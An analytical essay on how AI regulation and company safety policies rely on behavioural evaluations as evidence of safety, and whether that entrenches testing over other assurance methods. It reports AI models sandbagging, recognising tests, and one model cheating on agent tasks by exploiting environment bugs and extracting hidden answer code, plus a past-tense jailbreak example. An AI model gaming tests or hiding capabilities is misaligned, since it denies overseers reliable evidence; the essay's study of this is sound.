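# How AI law makes evaluations the standard evidence of safety, and whether this holds back other methods

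## Evidence of safety, evaluations and the meaning of entrenchment

AI assurance means giving others, such as regulators, customers or the public, justified grounds to believe that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of them cannot inspect the system themselves. Assurance is especially hard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer with little supervision. Developers train a large network on vast amounts of data and learn afterwards what it can do, rather than building each ability separately.

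Developers learn whether a model is safe mostly by testing it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It is "behavioural" when the tester looks only at the model's outputs, and "pre-deployment" when it takes place before the developer releases the model or puts it to wide use. Laws and government programmes for frontier models have largely adopted the same practice, so the evidence of safety they call for is mostly evaluation results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, notes that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive evidence.

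Here, entrenchment means that rules, institutions and habits make one assurance route hard to replace, even if a better one appears. An assurance route is a general way of producing reasons to believe that a system is safe. Evaluation is one such route, and how much its entrenchment would matter depends on what evaluations can establish.

### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluations are question sets, often called benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely cited example, contains 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. The tester sends each prompt to the model, scores each reply for harmfulness and reports how many replies failed. Other question sets are multiple-choice exams that measure knowledge.

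Agent tasks test whether a model can complete work by itself, using tools. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, maintains a suite of software tasks and reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model they are testing. A red team might find, for example, that a model refuses a harmful request in the present tense but answers the same request in the past tense, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues mention. Automated red-teaming works at a much larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had one language model write requests designed to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several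 Claude models were to supply those instructions.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Researchers might give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary internet search, set both groups the same laboratory-planning exercise, and measure the difference in their results. A question set cannot measure this difference.

Developers combine such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. In a typical judgement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places none of them at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement on self-improvement is a claim that a dangerous level of ability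 is absent, which calls for a different kind of evidence from a claim that one is present.

Evaluation is one of several ways to provide evidence that an AI system is safe. Formal verification seeks to prove mathematically that a system has a specified property for every input within stated limits. Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. A control argument is meant to show that the safeguards around a model would contain it even if the model tried to cause harm. Deployment evidence consists of monitoring records and incident reports from actual use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include any kind of evidence, so it can combine all of these with evaluations.

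### What a clean test result supports

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. The result is harder to interpret when the model doesn't complete the task, partly for statistical reasons.

Suppose a model fails, for example by giving a harmful answer, with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For small rates, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the number of runs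 needed for a range of rates. The last row below follows from the same formula.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The largest of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A perfect score on it would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 701. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures for every billion queries, and no suite of that size could detect such a rate.

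The calculation also depends on two assumptions that real tests often break, one of which is that the prompts are independent. Benchmark developers tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, a test set with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests. So 300 prompts with no failures are roughly equivalent to 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 3%. Careless counting can hide the problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

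The other assumption is that the test resembles actual use. A clean result bounds the failure rate only in situations like those tested, unless a further argument links them to other situations. A model could fail almost every time on a type of request that the test omits. Kaur compared two leading benchmarks with some 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers ordinary traffic, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

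Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a partial way around the problem of scale. They estimated how likely each prompt was to succeed if someone repeated it many times, rather than recording only whether it succeeded. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they fitted a line to the ten highest in a small test set and extrapolated. In forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000, the prediction fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Extending a test's reach a hundredfold is a real gain, but the method still assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The forecasts are also sensitive to the particular test set, because each line is fitted to only ten points.

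### Why a failed attempt does not prove inability

This section has so far treated the failure rate as a fixed number that more test runs would measure more precisely. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure because the result also depends on how skilfully the tester elicits them. The best-known version of this argument is in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024), by Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

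Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lays out the inference under dispute. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If it cannot, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The conclusion follows only if the list of harms is complete, if no model could do the dangerous task while failing the proxy, and if the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled method for checking that last condition, since more training, better tools or a new way of prompting may always succeed where earlier attempts failed.

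Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. In Project Naptime, Google researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work. The model then exploited 71% of the buffer overflows on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

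How much this matters depends on the risk. For misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out the dangerous ability, and they can have versions of the model without safety training, the right to retrain it, and more time. Evaluators lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or a thief takes them. For a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, evaluators have no human attacker to compare themselves with, and the model might use abilities that no evaluator found or deliberately underperform in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Forecasts about future models need even stronger assumptions. Companies' policies often involve looking for "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart find no good reason to trust that the precursors will come first,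 or early enough.

The argument is strongest against unqualified claims of safety. The Naptime case shows that poor elicitation can hide much of what a model can do, but one case cannot show how common such jumps are. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that newer models, trained from the start to act as agents, may depend less on scaffolding. Evaluators can take a middle position between an absolute upper bound and no bound by reporting that a competent team with stated tools and a stated budget could not get the model to do a task. That finding is useful to anyone worried about weaker attackers, but it loses its value when the tools improve, so it needs an expiry date.

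### Models that recognise tests

Barnett and Thiergart treated deliberate underperformance mostly as a future risk. Researchers have since measured one of its preconditions, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of actual use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best.

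The experiment measures what a model can recognise when asked, but provides little evidence of whether the model raises the question by itself or acts on the answer. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on one group of its tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues, who cite both results, treat spoken awareness as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The most direct evidence that recognition affects what a test measures comes from several other studies they cite, in which researchers changed the internal signals tied to test awareness and safety-relevant behaviour shifted as a result.

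A model that recognises a test may behave well because it believes someone is watching, or misbehave because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. In both cases, the score no longer measures how the model behaves in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator's reason was that the model's outputs showed awareness of being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

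METR met a related problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the task suite is reliable. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

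METR nevertheless judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It relied on expert judgement to claim that the capability was absent, after its own headline measurement had failed to settle the matter. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt enough for people to catch. But it added that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that traditional pre-deployment testing cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

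### Where tests remain the best evidence

Evaluation results still have value, and Kaur argues at length against critics who come close to denying it. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to only 0.5%. If it gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates were instead one in 100,000 and half that, the same result would shift the odds by less than 1%. A benchmark can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare catastrophes, and the developer can work out in advance which case applies.

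Skilled testing can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In another calculation, Kaur assumes for illustration that a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If such a team fails to elicit harmful behavior, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. To estimate the success rate of a real campaign against unsafe models, testers would have to try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish the result. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary. Its harm rates are assumptions, but the contrast between common and rare failures does not depend on the exact figures.

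The alternatives also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques for explaining a model's outputs from its internal workings remain unreliable, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy, but admit that they have no adequate answer to what should replace them in that role. A well-run test is often the best evidence available today for a bounded claim, such as that a model refuses a known class of request at least 99% of the time, or that a capable team with a given tool kit could not get it to write a working exploit. A lawmaker who wanted evidence this year therefore had good reason to ask for tests.

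### Default, lock-in and lost effort

Critics of evaluation-based rules tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that evaluation is the default, that it is entrenched, and that the rules reduce work on other methods.

The claim that evaluation is the default describes current practice. It would gain support if legal texts named tests more often and in more detail than other evidence, if developers' safety reports consisted mainly of test results, and if government bodies spent most of their technical effort on testing. Li and colleagues already call evaluations the primary evidence base for safety cases across the industry, and Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. Evaluation can be the default even if other methods are also used. Bengio and colleagues list audits, field-testing and probabilistic risk assessment among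 the practices available for general-purpose AI.

Lock-in means that a practice is hard to change, and the popularity of testing cannot establish that. If no better method is ready, everyone will use tests whether or not the rules make it hard to switch. Lock-in would show in a case where another method offered evidence at least as good for some claim, but developers or regulators stayed with tests because the law recognised nothing else, because amending it would take years, or because staff and contracts already depended on testing. For example, it would be evidence of lock-in if a regulator rejected a sound proof and demanded the usual test report, and evidence against it if the regulator accepted the proof instead. Until such a case arises, the evidence has to come from the legal texts, from how easily the responsible bodies can revise them, and from older industries where a better method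 did appear.

The claim that the rules reduce work on other routes is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rules. Money, staff or publications devoted to verification or mechanistic evidence would have to fall, or grow more slowly, after the rules arrived, and the change would have to be larger among developers the rules cover than among others. Testimony from a laboratory that it had moved interpretability researchers onto compliance testing would also help. Low investment in the alternatives is weak evidence by itself, because developers also test models for commercial reasons and might neglect the alternatives even without the rules. The rules could also reduce this work without causing lock-in, if they draw talent away for a few years and regulators later change them without much trouble. If regulators give developers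 no way to use the results of research on the alternatives, there can be lock-in even while that research flourishes.

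## How company testing policies became the model for law

The procedure at the centre of today's rules for frontier models was proposed by researchers in 2023. Three leading companies wrote versions of it into their own policies, and in 2024 a larger group of companies promised governments that they would do the same. The EU and California included it in their rules in 2025. Each step brought in more companies, but along the way the procedure lost several conditions that its first advocates had attached to it.

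### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early blueprint. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that later published the first detailed policies. They began by comparing AI with food, drugs, airliners and cars, where regulators rely on tools for assessing the risks of new products. They argued that model evaluation was one of the main tools available for general-purpose AI.

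"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed that evaluators check whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. It listed nine dangerous abilities to check for, including attacking computer systems, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. As a rule of thumb, it said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Under this rule, ability alone is enough to trigger strong safeguards, as it is under the capability thresholds in later company policies.

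Under the blueprint, a developer would test smaller or earlier models before a large training run, then test the new model at intervals during training, again before release, and after release. The results would feed into risk assessments, which would inform decisions to pause training, restrict access or cancel a release. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

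Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that in a mature system a developer might need approval from an external auditor or a regulator before starting a risky training run, and they advised policymakers to make external audits mandatory. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed overtrust in evaluations among the limitations of their own proposal. They wrote that evaluators should eventually examine how a model produces its behaviour, because a model that understands its situation could behave well on purpose during a test.

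### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. A typical policy starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible path from a model's abilities to severe harm. The company uses this to set a capability threshold and chooses evaluations to show whether a model is approaching it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect its weights better against theft and limit what users can do with it. The company commits to halting deployment or development if these safeguards are inadequate.

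Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft set similar thresholds, each describing how much a model would raise the abilities of a person with a given level of skill. Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk is meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Microsoft, which wrote its policy later, defined its "High" level partly as meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education.

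The companies adopted the blueprint's use of a model's abilities as a trigger and its schedule of repeated tests, but they were more cautious about outside control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three original policies and reports that they describe the shared elements in more detail than the commitments governments later obtained from a wider group. On oversight, the three companies said only that they intended to explore a role for third parties or boards. The developer still decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

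In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments in Seoul. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and put the necessary mitigations in place. Four more companies joined later. The commitments were voluntary, but governments could now expect all twenty companies to follow a practice that had previously been limited to three.

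By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. An updated comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts how many of the twelve policies contain each element.

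| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Eliciting a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

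Capability thresholds, the core of the original idea, became less common as more companies signed up. All three early policies used them, but three of the twelve (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) do not. The rarest element is a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests, which is a significant gap because test results depend heavily on how well this is done. The count covers only written commitments, so a company may do this well without promising to. None of the nine common elements concerns evidence from a model's internal workings, which the 2023 paper had called for evaluators to develop.

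### From company thresholds to legal texts

The EU published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code in a process open to many interested groups. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the AI Act. That September, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which regulates developers of frontier models.

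METR compares passages from the Code and SB 53 with the company policies, and the provisions on thresholds closely resemble each other. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. These tiers must refer to model capabilities, and may also include the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers, like the "High" and "Critical" levels OpenAI already used.

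The Code adds that at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. This prevents a developer from running out of thresholds as its models improve. It also means that a signatory must always justify its belief that its model has not reached some dangerous level of ability. The structure borrowed from company policies therefore relies most on tests for the kind of claim they are worst at supporting.

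The order of events and the shared vocabulary are consistent with the drafters having copied the companies. But the similar wording could also have a common source, since drafters could read the 2023 blueprint as easily as the companies could. METR, which made the comparison, had introduced the concept of these policies and so has some interest in their influence. Even so, by 2025 any drafter looking for an example of how to govern catastrophic risk from AI would have found a dozen company policies with much the same structure. The safest conclusion is that company practice gave lawmakers their template, whether or not they took particular sentences from it.

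Company testing policies also became a model for law without being intended as one. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an opinion essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes METR as saying that its early work on these policies was a first step safety-minded companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". If that was the intention, lawmakers modelled regulation on a measure meant to fill the gap until regulation arrived.

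### How common practice becomes the benchmark

The Code and SB 53 raise a concern about entrenchment because both refer to current industry practice. Borrowing a practice would not entrench it by itself, since lawmakers could replace it later. But the Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and SB 53 has developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Where a duty depends on these phrases, what developers commonly do helps determine what the law expects of them.

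Suppose a developer finds a way to detect deliberate underperformance from a model's internal computations, and the method works better than any behavioural test. It is not yet best practice, because no other provider has accepted it. The developer can add it to the usual tests but would take a legal risk by replacing them with it, so the developer pays for both. Competitors have little reason to endorse a method that would raise their own costs, and best practice will not change until they do.

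METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt as their own policy, is already a small example of company practice and law influencing each other. It draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on METR's survey of existing company policies. A company that adopts the template will have a policy similar to those of earlier companies, and that policy will count as further evidence of industry practice. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard, might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

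If several leading developers adopted a better method, the same mechanism could change the legal standard without a vote in any legislature. There are few such developers, so a handful of decisions might be enough. A law that prescribed a particular test by name would be much harder to change. References to best practice therefore favour whatever method is common, which is currently testing, and the first company to adopt a different one would face the most difficulty.

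### An inventory of 21 instruments

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is the broadest attempt to show that rules across the world share this preference. Seth and Sankarapu, both at Lexsi Labs, compiled 21 laws, codes, guidelines and other instruments. Seventeen are national or international, appeared after 2019 and come from thirteen jurisdictions. The other four are there for comparison and include the companies' own frameworks and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

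For each instrument, they asked what kind of evidence it accepts and how much access to the model that evidence requires. Their scale of access runs from behavioural access, through documents and partial access to internal data, to full access to the weights and the training process. They then judged whether an independent party could check the underlying safety claim with the access outside evaluators have today.

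Behavioural access appears in 17 of the 21 rows, and nine rows list nothing else. The only row with full access to the model is the vetoed bill. This pattern extends well beyond the two texts that most discussion concentrates on. The paper attributes it to an "incentive gradient". Developers want to release quickly, governments want their countries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to carry out than deeper examination. These pressures have separate causes, but all favour the quicker kind of evidence. Once regulators accept behavioural evidence, later instruments are likely to adopt the same standard.

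Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four rows against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their claim that the gap between rules and evidence is widening is qualitative. They present the loop as a reason to expect the gap to persist, not as a demonstrated cause.

The paper's text also counts four instruments in the worst category, but its table shows three, apparently because the text counts SB 1047 twice. The authors write that SB 53, one of the four rows they checked, dropped civil penalties, although the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They place SB 53 in the worst category because they read it as requiring claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. But the provision on thresholds has developers describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, so the law, read literally, might belong in a milder category.

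The inventory also classes its oldest entry as behavioural: the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which came four years before the first company policy. If that classification is right, company policies cannot be the only source of the preference for behavioural evidence. They added a detailed procedure, with thresholds, schedules and planned responses, which lawmakers could then adopt.

### Tests in the place of standards

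In most industries, a benchmark for good practice would come from a technical standard, and evaluations would then check whether a product meets it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) use this definition in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* and argue that the order is reversed in AI, where evaluations came first and now stand in for standards that nobody has agreed.

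The substitution matters because standards get their authority from the process used to develop them. The International Organization for Standardization has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and policies for dealing with objections. A company can publish a new benchmark without any such process and still describe it as though it had the same authority. Since there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, the company can also choose those that serve its interests. Abdu and Jacobs add that companies making evaluations gain a reputation for expertise in the subjects the tests cover, such as child safety and elections, where other specialists might be better qualified.

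Developers broadly agree that they should test for dangerous capabilities, but they agree much less on which tests to use, how much effort to put into them, or what score should cause alarm. This is a weakness in the phrase "industry-consensus best practices". A legal standard based on consensus firmly establishes testing as the method but sets only loose requirements for its quality. Developers can then easily replace one benchmark with another, but it is harder for them to replace benchmarks with a different way of showing that a system is safe.

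Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations are made, with a real say for the public and for people the systems affect. They do not expect this to solve every problem, since powerful firms have also bent standards to their own ends. Their essay analyses how people talk about evaluations and does not measure the effect on what developers do. Their proposal could also entrench testing further. If a standards body spent years agreeing on a set of tests, the tests would be better, but there would also be a stronger reason to keep relying on testing. A standard that specified which claim needs support but left the method open would carry less of this risk.

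### Who gains from a testing requirement

Testing requirements create demand for testers. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around late 2024, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that lobby for evaluations in law, so that these groups are in effect advocating for their sister organisations' continued funding. He also cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

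Commercial customers will pay for checks on everyday problems, but tests for catastrophic risks depend more on philanthropy and government. Evaluators of catastrophic risks therefore have a stronger interest in public mandates than most testing firms do. Leicht also explains that lawmakers were receptive because evaluations seem scientifically neutral, are in principle acceptable to all political camps, and cost industry little as long as the requirements stay light. He warns that developers benefit too, because an alarming test result also serves as advertising for a powerful model.

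None of this shows that evaluators promoted testing for money. Leicht gives no funding figures, and people who believe that tests reduce catastrophic risk would both build them and argue for them. He supports evaluations as a policy tool and proposes to protect them by separating the organisations that run tests from those that campaign for testing requirements. Motive matters less to entrenchment than the fact that a group of skilled organisations now depends on testing for income and standing, while no group of comparable size argues for other methods.

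The ControlAI adviser's essay makes the harsher charge that evaluators have drawn effort away from regulation and depend on companies for access to models. Critics in the comments replied that evaluators had often helped to get laws passed, including the EU AI Act and SB 53. One commenter argued that a lawmaker who wants to constrain AI companies needs a means of enforcement, and that it is easier to make an existing voluntary practice compulsory than to create a new one. Both sides offer opinion, and the essay recommends ControlAI's own campaign as an alternative use of funds. But the commenter's point fits the events of 2023 to 2025 better than the claim that evaluators crowded out regulation, since lawmakers did pass legislation and it adopted what evaluators had built.

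### Company practice since the laws

Anthropic has continued to change what it offers as evidence even with the Code and SB 53 in place, which suggests that the loop has not stopped companies from experimenting. It published a Risk Report in February 2026, and METR reviewed the section on risks from automated research and development. In March, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In such a review, an outsider can question the developer's reasoning as well as its test scores.

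Later that month METR described a different exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and keeping them secure, and found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise tested the safeguards around the model, and its results can support or undermine a control argument. The 2023 blueprint had asked for intensive security testing of the infrastructure around dangerous models, so in this respect practice is now closer to the blueprint than the first policies were.

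These cases show that the rules let a willing developer add other evidence. They are weaker evidence against lock-in, because Anthropic added this work to its evaluations and did not ask a regulator to accept it in place of them. They also involve only one company and one reviewer, which is far from an industry consensus. Whether a developer could substitute other evidence for evaluations depends on the exact wording of the duties, and the EU's duties are the most detailed.

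## Evaluation duties and exceptions in the EU AI Act

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models four duties. The first is to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The other three, as CSET summarises them, are to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the model and its infrastructure secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most capable models.

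The Act lists evaluation separately from risk assessment. If a developer found a better way to assess risk, that method would count towards the risk assessment duty, but the developer would still have to evaluate its model and carry out adversarial testing.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice supplies it for companies that choose to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

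The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Code's text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

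### One model's path to release

Suppose a signatory is training a model more capable than any it has released. The signatory needs a Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risks, and must finalise this document at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. During training, the signatory runs light tests, often automated, at points fixed in advance, such as after a given amount of computing. These tests need not meet the quality standards that apply later.

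Before release comes a full assessment. The developer must always consider four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer adds any other systemic risks it identifies, then writes scenarios for each risk and analyses them. Tests are only part of this analysis. The developer also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews. It works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity.

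Measure 3.2 requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", using methods that suit the model and the risk. The Code places the state of the art above best practice, which it defines by what providers accept. A developer therefore has less reason to follow common practice, because it cannot defend an outdated test by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

The Code gives eight examples of methods, including question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it. The examples do not include mathematical proof or examination of a model's internals. Developers may use other methods, but they must always include some open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour.

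The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for, among other things, the chance that its tests failed to reveal the model's full capabilities. CSET points out that developers themselves choose how much risk to accept. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

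By the time it releases a model, the developer normally has to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, and the measure does not restrict what evidence the developer may use.

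Measure 7.3 covers the supporting documents and gives much more detail on tests than on anything else. The developer must report all relevant results and explain how it scored each test and drew out the model's abilities. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer can include other kinds of evidence in the justification, but the Code has no comparable guidance on presenting them.

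For its most capable models, the developer must usually update the report at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think that events have undermined the justification. One of the Code's examples of such an event is a material improvement in evaluation methods, so a developer cannot treat the tests it ran at release as final.

### The quality of the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code addresses many of the problems that make clean test results hard to interpret. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test setting. The Code suggests showing this with large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. Evaluations also need external validity, so that the result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. The Code sets no minimum sample size or confidence level,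 so it is up to the developer to justify, and the AI Office to judge, whether 300 clean runs are enough for a given claim.

Developers must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities. They must use methods that at least match those of the attackers in the relevant scenario, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code requires more here than several of the company policies do, but developers can still only document their efforts.

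Test teams need suitable expertise, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, teams also need access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must appoint independent outside evaluators unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

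Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Where the Code insists on capability tests

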